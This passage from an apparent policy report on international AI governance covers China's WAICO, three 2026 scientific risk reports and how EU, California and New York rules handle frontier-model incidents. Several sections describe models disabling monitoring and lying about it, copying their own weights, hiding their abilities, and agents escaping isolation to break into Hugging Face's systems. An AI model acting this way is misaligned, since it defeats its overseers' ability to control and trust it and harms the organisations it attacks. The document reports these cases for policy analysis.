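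1. An independent technical panel with rotating members writes a library of scenarios, such as a cyberattack that disables the safety systems of a biological laboratory.
2. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies each file a plan for the scenarios. It states what would trigger action, what they would do, and what money or staff they have set aside.
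3. The public authority that runs the registry compares the plans. It looks for gaps, for overlaps and for steps that depend on somebody else acting first.
4. Drills and real incidents show which plans work, and the panel updates the library.

Suppose one scenario had been a model under test entering another company's systems. OpenAI might have planned to stop the test as soon as the victim called, while Hugging Face might have assumed that the attacker was a criminal and planned to go straight to the police. Someone comparing the two plans would have noticed that neither company had a contact at the other, which is easy to fix in advance.

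The plans would also have to be backed by incentives. A company with a good plan could receive lighter regulation, public computing power or government contracts. A company might also have to post a bond and lose it if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. The public could see the scenarios, but only the authority and the organisations involved would see the detailed responses, since an attacker could exploit them.

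Mengesha thinks that openness about plans might improve coordination considerably even without legal commitments. The registry therefore suits a network, and the Paris signatories could begin with a shared set of scenarios. The incentives are harder to include, because somebody needs the authority to hold a bond and decide that a company has forfeited it. National regulators could do this separately for the companies in their own countries. The regulator for Google, Meta and xAI would be American, and the United States has not joined the Paris arrangement.

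## The case for putting development and sovereignty first

Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate. They worry more that their hospitals, schools and companies will come to depend on AI they cannot afford, adapt or influence. Many therefore want affordable access to AI and the skills to use it before they agree to restrictions. China has made itself the main advocate of this position, and in July 2026 it founded an international organisation to promote it.

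### Why access should come before restrictions

Computing power gives a rough idea of how far behind most countries are. The UN's scientific panel on AI released its preliminary report shortly before the UN meeting in Geneva in July. The Indian Express quotes its figures for 2025:

| | Share of computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters | Notable AI models produced |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 59 |
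| China | 15% | 35 |
| Rest of the world | 10% | 13 |

The panel sorted the clusters by location, so a data centre that an American company runs in Malaysia would count towards the rest of the world's share. Other countries therefore probably control less than 10%. The figures may understate China's share, because they leave out clusters that outsiders have not identified, and Chinese institutions produced about a third of the notable models.

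A country with little computing power has to rent it from abroad, or rent finished models. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, quotes the panel's warning that such countries may gain access "while losing practical control over its standards, safeguards and local fit". Something like this happened in June, when customers abroad lost access to two Anthropic models because of American export controls.

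These countries also have little say in the rules. The Chinese state newspaper 经济日报's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026) calls them seriously under-represented. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists unequal development as an obstacle to cooperation. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in Shanghai in July that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

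A safety rule can also keep latecomers out. Under Belfield's chip treaty, a country that had no AI regulator and was building its first large data centre would have to wait for approval from states that already had their chips. President Xi Jinping warned in July against stretching the idea of national security in AI, which The Business Times' *Waico* interprets as a rebuttal of American policy. China has an obvious interest in making this argument because American chip controls target it, but Kenya or Brazil could have their own reasons to object to such a treaty.

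The most persuasive part of the case is that building technical capacity also improves safety. The UN panel found that developing countries are disproportionately vulnerable to the misuse of AI because they have fewer means of coping with it. A government without engineers cannot check whether a model's safeguards work in its country's languages, and it will struggle to contain an AI-assisted attack on its power grid. Training engineers would help with both.

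The idea that access must come first is harder to defend. Training engineers takes years, and a model from California could do damage in Nairobi in the meantime. Governments could also oversee models and expand access at the same time, since testing a few developers' models does not stop anyone from training engineers elsewhere. The order matters only when a restriction takes away access, as Belfield's chip treaty would.

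### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, as China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported. Under the proposal, any sovereign state could join, whatever its political system or values. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which a group of mostly rich countries launched in 2020, instead defines itself by human rights and its members' shared democratic values.

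By December 2026, WAICO had a treaty, 38 founding members and a headquarters in Shanghai, but it had shown little sign of practical work. It got there in four steps:

- **16 July 2026.** Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).
- **30–31 July.** Eight more signed. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam.
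- **Early November.** With membership at 38, China became the first country to ratify. An official of its planning agency said on 3 November that China was still working to bring the organisation into operation, as 第一财经's *我国正推动世界人工智能合作组织实体化运行进程* (2026) reports.
- **26 November.** Russia's decree accepting the agreement took effect. The Russian site Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives the same date for the agreement itself, but it may have confused the two.

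The agreement provides for a Council to make decisions and a Secretariat to carry them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. India's World describes a mandate covering capacity-building, technical standards, compatibility between systems, open-source AI and coordination with the UN. None of this requires WAICO to inspect developers or check whether governments keep their promises, so it differs greatly from the body the September signatories want to explore.

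WAICO's members have their own priorities for the organisation. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that an Iranian official asked for affordable access to computing power and models for every country, and criticised "unilateral coercive measures". The official was speaking in Beijing, at what the article calls the organisation's first summit. Because Iran is under American sanctions, access is a matter of foreign policy for it as well as development.

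China has made the most concrete offer so far. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That averages 1,000 places a year for all developing countries together. The training would help, but engineers would still need somewhere to run their models.

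No G7 or EU country was among the first 29 members. China has reportedly invited the European Commission to join, according to Зеркало.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*. Its ambassador in Washington invited the United States shortly before President Trump's November visit to Shenzhen, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. European critics are wary. CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* objects that Serbia's membership has lent legitimacy to a body "built to normalize Beijing's alternative to rights-based AI governance".

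Some members seem to think that joining does not mean choosing a side. India's World lists Kenya and South Africa among WAICO's founders, and the leaders of both countries signed the September call. Kenya also belongs to the network of AI security institutes.

### How WAICO compares with other institutions

A month before the founding, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the proposal with fourteen other AI governance texts and institutions. They scored each one's emphasis on a set of principles at 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of these scores into an index:

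orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A positive result means sovereignty and development outweigh rights and safety, and a negative result means the reverse. The researchers also scored membership from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body open to every state. They scored formal structure by giving one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

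| Institution or text | Orientation | Openness of membership | Formal structure (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| International network of AI safety institutes | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would fill a gap, because no existing organisation combines open membership, no test of values, and an agenda that puts development first. The scores support this less firmly than Guey and colleagues suggest. Three principles raise a text's score and only two lower it, so a text with full marks for all five would score +1.0. UNESCO's text has that score, is also open to every state, and also gives development the highest emphasis. WAICO would fill a gap only if +1.0 is treated as the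 centre of the scale.

The index also treats safety and development as opposites, although a government can want both. WAICO's score of +2.0 is poor evidence that it would neglect safety, because it could get that score with full marks for safety if it also had full marks for the three positive principles and none for rights. China's action plan of July 2025 lists safety and controllability among its principles, and Xi called in July 2026 for AI to remain under human control, as InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports.

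A larger problem is that the researchers judged WAICO by its founding statements but several of the others by negotiated legal texts. An organization can easily promise openness and development for all before anyone has had to pay for them or settle a dispute. The EU AI Act had to specify what companies must do, so its priorities are bound to look narrower. Guey and colleagues acknowledge this difference, and they also acknowledge that they did not formally test whether other coders would give the same scores. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which is another reason to want an independent check.

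They made testable predictions that WAICO would attract mainly developing countries, impose no political conditions, and share few members with GPAI. The first has come true. On the second, Tehran Times describes the signed agreement as free of conditions about values or political systems. The third has mostly held, although Brazil and Serbia belong to both bodies. WAICO's score for formal structure is already out of date, since the agreement gives the organization a charter, a secretariat and a defined membership.

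The study also found, without relying on the index, that none of the eight Western-led texts and institutions it covered made the gap between rich and poor countries a central concern, while six of the other seven did. The complaint that existing bodies have neglected development therefore has some basis, whatever China's motives for raising it.

### Whether private investment brings independence

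More data centres do not necessarily give a country more control over its AI. In the magazine Tech Policy Press, McNeil criticises the UN panel for warning that a few companies hold too much power while recommending a rapid spread of AI that relies on private investment. A country might build a data centre through a local company but fill it with Nvidia chips, run it on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud software, and use OpenAI's models. The same few firms could still raise prices or change the terms.

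McNeil sees the same danger in the panel's proposed Global AI Fund. If large technology companies supply the fund's money, computing time and models, poorer countries will learn to build on those companies' products. McNeil would like the UN to consider how to redistribute control over the infrastructure, but accepts that it cannot do so through binding resolutions.

China's best reply is open-source AI. Its planning agency promised in November to promote open-source models and to encourage countries to build systems that suit their own cultures and needs. A government that has downloaded a model can adapt it to local languages, run it on its own machines, and keep using its copy if the developer or a foreign government later cuts off access. This addresses much of McNeil's worry about models, but not the worry about chips, which the government still has to buy from others.

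Refusing investment would not make a country independent either, since it would have to rent all its computing power from abroad. It would do better to buy from several competing suppliers. The Global AI Fund could help if governments paid into it in cash and let recipients choose what to buy. McNeil's objection to the fund applies only to the extent that technology companies provide the contributions, so the case for the fund depends largely on whether richer governments would pay instead.

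Open models could also replace dependence on American companies with dependence on China. The Business Times argues that WAICO can shape how countries use AI without any formal authority, and a government that takes its training, standards and models from one country will find it expensive to switch later. Open models protect a government from being cut off, but they also make oversight harder. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot recall it if it proves dangerous, and some users will remove its safeguards.

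### What India and Kenya stand to lose from safety rules

Governments that need foreign money for data centres have a reason to avoid rules that might deter investors. The leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which includes China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, promise to promote investment in AI in a text reproduced in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. In the same text, they ask for "a balance between development and security" in international regulation. That wording leaves each government free to decide how to weigh safety against development.

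India is buying computing hardware through its national IndiaAI Mission and hopes to have strong AI companies of its own. Strict rules on training or releasing models would constrain those companies while they were still trying to catch up, and could make India less attractive to the foreign companies it wants to host. This may be why the New Delhi declaration recognised voluntary, industry-led measures on security, and why India stayed out of the September call. That is only an inference from what India has and has not signed, and diplomatic reasons may have mattered as much.

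Kenya can support strict international rules for AI developers and still want light rules for investors at home. It has no frontier developer, so companies in California or Hangzhou would pay for mandatory testing before release, while Kenyans would share the benefit. A Kenyan law that imposed heavy duties on data centres or on businesses using AI would be riskier for Kenya, because investors could choose a neighbouring country instead.

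## Do overlapping scientific reports give governments a shared picture?

Governments that disagree about how to oversee frontier AI could still agree about how dangerous the models are. Three international reports from 2026 are meant to provide that common ground. The reports largely agree on what could go wrong, but they define the risks differently and don't treat them as equally urgent. Some of their agreement comes from the same experts reading the same measurements.

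### Who wrote the reports

The longest-running series grew out of the Bletchley summit. Its second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), came out on 3 February, according to a press release carried by the Australian news agency AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Yoshua Bengio chairs the report. Governments and international organisations nominated advisers who commented on drafts, but a writing team of more than 30 people had the final say. The UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, provided the secretariat.

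The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of its own in August 2025. In February 2026 it voted to appoint the panel's 40 members for three-year terms, according to Minkara (2026) of the UN's information centre in Washington. The United States objected, but members serve in a personal capacity, so two Americans sit on the panel, as do two Chinese experts. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The panel released its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) on 1 July, a few days before governments met in Geneva. It plans to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027, according to a press release from the United Nations (2026).

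The United States is also missing from the 29 countries that Bengio's report lists as having nominated advisers, although China is included. Many of the report's writers and senior advisers work at American universities, but the US government, which has more frontier developers on its soil than any other, has kept its distance from both projects. This weakens any claim that governments share the same picture.

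Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's November report comes from the World Internet Conference's AI committee. Everyone in the writing group works for a Chinese institution or for the conference, though Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-led the project, is at Cambridge. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent contributed, as did the British Standards Institution. Bengio's report also involved companies, with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI among its reviewers.

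| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | World Internet Conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2026, using evidence from before December 2025 | July 2026 | November 2026, with data on countries up to 31 August |
| Scope | New risks from the most capable general-purpose models | Benefits and risks of AI in seven areas, from science to child safety | Frontier AI outside the military, and how ready countries are to govern it |
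| Main finding on frontier risk | Abilities are growing quickly, and testing before release is becoming less reliable | Safeguards cannot keep up, and nobody has reliable ways to control highly autonomous systems | Crime, false information and failures in critical systems are the most pressing; catastrophic risks need assessment in advance |
| Policy advice | None | "Policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" | Five mechanisms for cooperation |

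The restriction on advice is meant to let governments accept a finding about what models can do without accepting anybody's preferred law. But the UN panel comes close to giving advice when it writes that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems" and calls a UN-based platform a promising place for developers, governments and scientists to meet. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who was not under that restriction, told governments at the launch "do not wait", according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*.

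### What the reports mean by loss of control

All three reports agree that the consequences of people losing control of AI systems could be severe and hard to reverse, that models have shown worrying behaviour in tests, and that nobody can yet guarantee control over much more capable systems. They differ on what counts as losing control and how close it is.

Bengio and colleagues use the strictest definition of loss of control, which requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. They write that a system would need the ability to undermine its overseers, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gave it enough access to do harm. In one of the early signs they describe from the laboratory, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated monitoring and then made false statements about it. In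 another study, a model copied to new servers what researchers had presented as its own code and weights. But agents still lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems did not pose an immediate risk of loss of control.

The United Nations panel uses the term more loosely, to mean losing control of "one or more AI agents". It says the risk grows as people give agents more freedom to act. It judges that current oversight cannot manage this risk, mainly because testers have no reliable way to detect when a model is hiding its abilities or intentions. It also reports growing evidence of agents violating their instructions.

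Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh list loss of control under "Catastrophic and Existential Risks", along with deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous abilities. They also discuss superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or far exceeds the best human performance across important fields. They want developers to proceed cautiously until they have shown that such systems would be safe and controllable, but they consider harms that are already frequent, such as fraud, more pressing.

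Because the reports define loss of control differently, a minister who asked officials whether it had already happened could get different answers depending on which report they had read. The July break-in at Hugging Face would not count under the definition in Bengio's report, because Hugging Face contained it. It could count under the UN panel's wording, because OpenAI had lost control of at least one agent for a time. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, the only ones writing after the break-in, cite it as evidence in their discussion of catastrophic risks.

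Some of the difference in urgency comes from when the reports were published. In February, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. By November, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's chart of similar tasks included a warning that estimates beyond 16 hours were highly uncertain. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the November chart counts tasks that an agent completes only half the time. Even so, the February judgement that agents could not work alone for long periods is clearly out of date.

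Bengio's own statements can also seem to disagree more than they do. His February report found no immediate risk from the systems of the time. In July he said that science could not guarantee AI would not cause catastrophic harm "as capabilities continue to increase". These can both be true, since the first is about existing models and the second is about future ones, but someone who had read only the first would have a very different sense of how long governments have than someone who had read only the second.

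### The evidence dilemma

Governments face what the UN panel calls an "evidence dilemma." They need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but the technology changes faster than the evidence arrives, so by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act.

Reliable evidence about frontier models is slow to emerge for several reasons. Developers mostly choose which test results to share. Models may have memorised the answers to public tests during training. Other tests have become too easy to distinguish a very capable model from an even better one. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the best models' scores rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. More testing of the same kind would not solve these problems. The panel suggests tests in changing, realistic environments, methods for examining what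 happens inside a model, and monitoring after release.

Bengio's report had used the same term in February, five months earlier, with a slightly different emphasis. It gave equal attention to the danger of waiting and the danger of acting too soon, which could leave a country stuck with rules that do not work. The UN panel's July report also mentions deciding on thin evidence, but it focuses more on the danger of waiting. Supporters of voluntary commitments would probably prefer Bengio's report, and Guterres's "do not wait" follows more naturally from the UN panel's.

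The dilemma is less severe for some policies than for others. A ban on a type of model could be an expensive mistake if the danger turned out to be small. A duty to report incidents costs much less and produces the evidence governments lack, so the argument for waiting until more is known is weak against it.

Faster reports help a little. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by lead authors Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, acknowledged that one report a year was too slow and introduced shorter "Key Updates". The second, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), covered technical safeguards and risk management. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), the number of companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled that year, but it was still uncertain how well the frameworks worked. Governments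 learn sooner that the frameworks exist, but they still have to decide whether to rely on them. The UN panel also plans short briefs between its annual reports.

### How ready 24 countries are

Unlike the other two, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's report assesses governments as well as models. The researchers looked for 130 specific facts about each of 24 countries, such as whether it has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They grouped the facts into 22 indicators and placed each country in one of five tiers on each indicator. The top two tiers count as "relatively stable arrangements". The report doesn't give countries an overall score or ranking.

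| Indicator | Countries with relatively stable arrangements, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Monitoring signs of risk | 16 |
| Taking part in international bodies and shared testing | 14 |
| Sharing warnings and holding exercises across borders | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 |
| Controlling how AI is deployed | 5 |

Two-thirds of the countries watch for risks, but only a quarter have a dependable way for people to report incidents. Twice as many countries take part in international bodies as share warnings across borders. Similarly, governments found it easier after Seoul to set up a network than to agree what to do in an emergency.

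The totals are approximate. The study counts only public evidence, so it can underrate a secretive government. Its scoring can also be generous, since a country can reach the second-highest tier for laws with a bill that is still before its legislature and one investigation of an AI product. "Relatively stable" may therefore describe quite limited measures. Only three of the 24 countries are in the lower-income group, so the figures provide little information about most of the governments that worry about access to AI. The researchers warn against applying the results to countries outside the sample.

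From these gaps they derive five mechanisms for cooperation:

1. **Testing.** Countries would begin by comparing their methods and running joint tests. Later they might accept one another's results.
2. **Verification.** Reviewers would check a company's records against its commitments, then test how its models behave. Eventually they might use technical checks built into the computer hardware.
3. **Incidents.** Countries would report incidents and near misses in a common format, name contacts in other countries, and practise their response together. The World Health Organization ran a multinational exercise of this kind for disease outbreaks in April 2026.
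4. **Agents and open models.** Developers and users would keep records of what an agent is allowed to do and who authorised it. Developers would release open models in phases, depending on how easily people could misuse them.
5. **Capacity building.** Countries with testing tools would share them, with materials in local languages and long-term technical support.

Much of what the World Internet Conference report proposes resembles the Paris Call of the same month, which has no Chinese signatories. The report's contributors are mostly Chinese, so experts on both sides seem to want similar technical work but are proposing it in separate forums.

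### Parallel warnings to European banks

European financial authorities produced a similar set of documents in the summer of 2026. On 7 July the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, warned about cyberattacks that use frontier models. The governor of the Bank of Finland writes in *Working together against new AI-enhanced cyber threats* (Rehn, 2026) that the European Central Bank's supervisors had asked large banks for action plans by autumn, and that the European Commission was working on the security assessment of frontier models.

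On 31 July the EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets issued a joint statement. According to the markets authority, ESMA (2026), it takes account of the ESRB's warning, the Commission's action plan, and publications by the central bank's supervisors and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. A bank's security team could therefore have had five sources to read on much the same danger.

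According to the joint *ESA Statement on frontier AI models* (EIOPA, 2026), AI tools can quickly find and exploit weaknesses, attack infrastructure that many firms share, and take advantage of a single point of failure across many institutions. The authorities encourage firms to adjust how they prevent, detect and manage such attacks.

Rehn thinks these efforts achieve more together than they would separately. As first vice-chair of the ESRB, he is hardly a neutral judge, but the bodies do have different roles, as he says. The ESRB can look at the whole system, the central bank's supervisors can demand a plan from a particular bank, and the Commission can propose rules. Three authorities also issued a joint statement instead of three separate ones. If a bank finds that two texts conflict, it can ask its supervisor which to follow.

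Governments reading the three scientific reports have nobody to ask about them. The reports lead to meetings at which each government decides for itself what to do, if anything. The European warnings repeat one another, but a supervisor can follow them up.

### Duplication or confirmation

The reports' agreement is less convincing than it would be if their authors had worked entirely independently. Bengio leads one report and jointly leads another. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir advised on the first and also sit on the UN panel. Ó hÉigeartaigh informally reviewed Bengio's report, and Malcolm Murray of SaferAI led one of its chapters before contributing to the World Internet Conference report, which repeatedly cites Bengio's.

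All three reports also illustrate the progress of AI agents with measurements from METR, an American nonprofit that estimates the length of the tasks that agents can complete. If METR's tasks turned out to be a poor guide to real work, all three reports would be wrong in the same way, so their agreement on this point is closer to one finding that three groups of experts accept than to three separate findings.

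That acceptance still has political value. A Chinese official may be reluctant to quote a document with a British government secretariat, but can quote one that Chinese researchers wrote with Chinese companies. This document takes loss of control seriously and cites OpenAI's and Anthropic's own accounts of their testing incidents, so officials who distrust each other's institutions can at least start from the same list of events.

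Duplication does more harm when the reports use the same words for different things. In Bengio's report, "systemic risk" covers the effects of widespread AI use on jobs and human autonomy. According to a footnote in that report, the EU's AI Act uses the term for large-scale harm from general-purpose models. The ESRB uses it for a threat to the stability of the financial system. Three European officials could all agree that systemic risk is rising when one means unemployment, another a dangerous model and the third a frozen payment network.

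The reports' main risk categories do not match either. Bengio's report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, while Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh sort them into five groups by effect. A large government can employ people to translate between the two sets of categories. Smaller governments are less able to do this, and the UN panel cites a count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. A shared glossary, with a table matching one set of categories to another, would cost little and probably help these countries more than a fourth report.

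### Carnegie's plan for two reports

In August 2024, before the UN panel existed, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, argued that no single report could do everything governments needed. A report that every country helps to write is slow and tends towards compromise. A small group of scientists can work quickly, but governments have less reason to accept what it finds. Their paper for the Carnegie Endowment therefore proposed two:

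- The UN would produce a broad report on AI every few years, with governments closely involved. The model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where 195 governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.
- Independent scientists would produce a narrower report every year on the risks of advanced AI. The network of AI safety institutes, the OECD or the International Science Council could give it a permanent home.

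The two bodies would stay separate but coordinate, for example by sharing advisers or holding joint events. The British-led report should continue until both bodies are ready.

About half of this plan has happened. There is now a broad UN report and a separate, narrower one on frontier risks. Bengio's team dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects from the 2026 edition, partly to avoid overlapping with the UN. The two reports are more closely coordinated than Pouget and colleagues suggested, because Bengio now helps to lead both. They had warned that too close a connection could slow the independent report or make the UN process less inclusive. Shared leadership also means that any loss of trust in Bengio would damage both reports.

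The independent report still has no permanent international home. The British government's institute shares the secretariat, and the copyright belongs to the Crown.

The UN departed further from the plan. Its panel of independent scientists and other experts reports every year, and governments do not approve the text. Carnegie's paper had advised against a purely scientist-led process at the UN because it might weaken the discussion of AI risks and still not win governments' support. The first concern looks exaggerated so far, since the panel uses stronger language on loss of control than Bengio's February report does. The second is more serious, because no government has had to endorse the panel's findings, and any of them can welcome the report in Geneva without considering it in domestic policy.

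The UN's choice was probably still the better one. An IPCC report typically takes five to seven years, so a similar report on AI begun after the Bletchley summit might not be ready until 2030. Line-by-line approval would also have required the agreement of the United States, which objected to the panel itself.

None of the groups behind the three reports could independently check what developers know about models they have not released, and closer government involvement would not have solved this problem. Pouget and colleagues noted that the first British-led assessment relied on published sources and could not use companies' confidential data. The UN panel writes that government experts mainly receive the test results developers choose to give them. The study of 24 countries used only public information.

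## What developers must report, and to whom

Laws in Europe and the United States now require developers to disclose some information that outside scientists cannot see. Developers use developer reports to describe a model's risks and safeguards to the public or a regulator, and incident notices to tell a regulator that something has gone wrong. Each law has its own forms, deadlines and recipients.

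Suppose an American developer releases a frontier model worldwide on 10 December 2026. The developer had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and used more than 10^26 operations to train the model, so the strictest duties in the state laws apply to it. It has signed the EU's Code of Practice and takes part in the Hiroshima reporting framework, a voluntary questionnaire that grew out of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has run the questionnaire since February 2025.

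### The filings for one release

The California entries below come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The New York entries come from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which finalized the RAISE Act. The European entries follow the AI Act and the Code as published in July 2025.

| Filing | Recipient | Deadline | Does the public see it? | In force in December 2026? |
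|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: notice that the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk" | European Commission | Two weeks after the developer knows the model will qualify | No, but the Commission must publish a list of such models | Yes |
| EU Code: safety framework | The Commission's AI Office | Five business days after the company confirms it | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce risks | Yes, for companies that signed |
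| EU Code: model report | AI Office | By release, with a short delay allowed | A summary, on the same condition | Yes, for companies that signed |
| SB 53: safety framework | The public | Changes within 30 days | Yes, with redactions | Yes |
| SB 53: transparency report | The public | By release | Yes, with redactions | Yes |
| SB 53: summaries of risks from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | No | Yes |
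| RAISE Act: disclosure statement | New York's Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027, then every two years | The state publishes a list of companies that have filed | No |
| RAISE Act: safety framework and transparency report | The public | As in California | Yes, with redactions | No |
| RAISE Act: summaries of risks from internal use | Department of Financial Services | Every three months, unless the state agrees to another schedule | No | No |
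| Hiroshima framework: questionnaire | OECD | Yearly | Yes | Running, but voluntary |

In the European model report, the most demanding document on the list, the developer has to explain why it considers the model's remaining risks acceptable. The AI Office receives the full explanation, but the public may see only a summary.

In California, by contrast, most of what the developer writes about the released model is public, and the state doesn't automatically receive a fuller version. The transparency report gives basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses, and summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk. The developer must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, though it need not have used any. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

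The Hiroshima questionnaire covers a company's general practices, such as how it identifies risks and manages incidents. The December model might not appear in a company's answers until the next yearly update, if at all. The answers are useful for comparing companies but would do little to help a regulator judge whether this model is dangerous.

The developer also avoids New York's transparency report for this model by releasing it in December, because that duty applies when a company deploys a model and the law starts on 1 January. A substantially modified version released in January would need a report. The developer must still register by 1 January through a portal the state has already opened, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports. The disclosure statement names the company's main owners and three people New York can contact. The company also pays a share of the cost of running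 DIGIT, the new state office that receives the filings.

### One incident under the same rules

Late in January, a customer in France uses the model as an agent. The agent escapes the customer's control and breaks into a hospital's computers, treatment stops, and a patient dies.

The developer would most likely have to tell New York within 72 hours, the AI Office within 10 days and California within 15. If the attack had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, the European deadline would be two days. If other patients were in immediate danger, both state laws would require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Hiroshima framework has no procedure for reporting individual incidents.

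Small changes to the story produce very different results:

| What happens | EU Code of Practice | California | New York from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer loses control of a model and someone dies | 10 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| An attack seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, but hurts nobody | 2 days | Usually only if damage exceeds $1 billion | Usually only if damage exceeds $1 billion |
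| Thieves copy the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and nobody is hurt | 5 days | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| Outside a test for such behaviour, a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, and this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | No deadline unless serious harm follows | 15 days | 72 hours |
| A dangerous failure causes no harm | No deadline | Usually not reportable | Usually not reportable |

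The rule on stolen weights is the most surprising. A developer cannot take the weights back, yet SB 53 and the RAISE Act require it to report the theft only if it results in death or bodily injury, when a warning would be much less useful. On deception, the American laws go further than the Code, since they can require a report before anyone has been harmed.

The deadlines also start at different moments. The European deadline starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, and California's starts when the developer discovers the incident. New York's starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has, which makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging the investigation.

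When deadlines are short, the first report will often be wrong. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, warns against deadlines that assume the company has already found the cause. The three laws handle this fairly well. Both states accept amended reports, and the Code asks for a first notice, updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

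### Why the July break-in was not reportable

The break-in at Hugging Face was the first real test of California's reporting rule. State officials concluded that it did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

This is unsurprising given the wording of SB 53, which defines a "critical safety incident" as unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that causes death or injury, or the kind of deception in the table. Catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's agents broke into another company and read some of its data, but there is no sign of physical injury or of losses on that scale.

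*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes how agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate and worked together to reach the internet. Officials could have argued about whether this was deception, since escaping a test environment does not necessarily involve deceiving its operators. The law also requires evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk.

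New York copied California's definition almost word for word, so the RAISE Act probably wouldn't have covered the break-in either. The European Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cyberattack. But the European duties mainly cover models that a company puts on the market, and the agents were mostly running an internal research model, so OpenAI could have disputed whether the duties applied.

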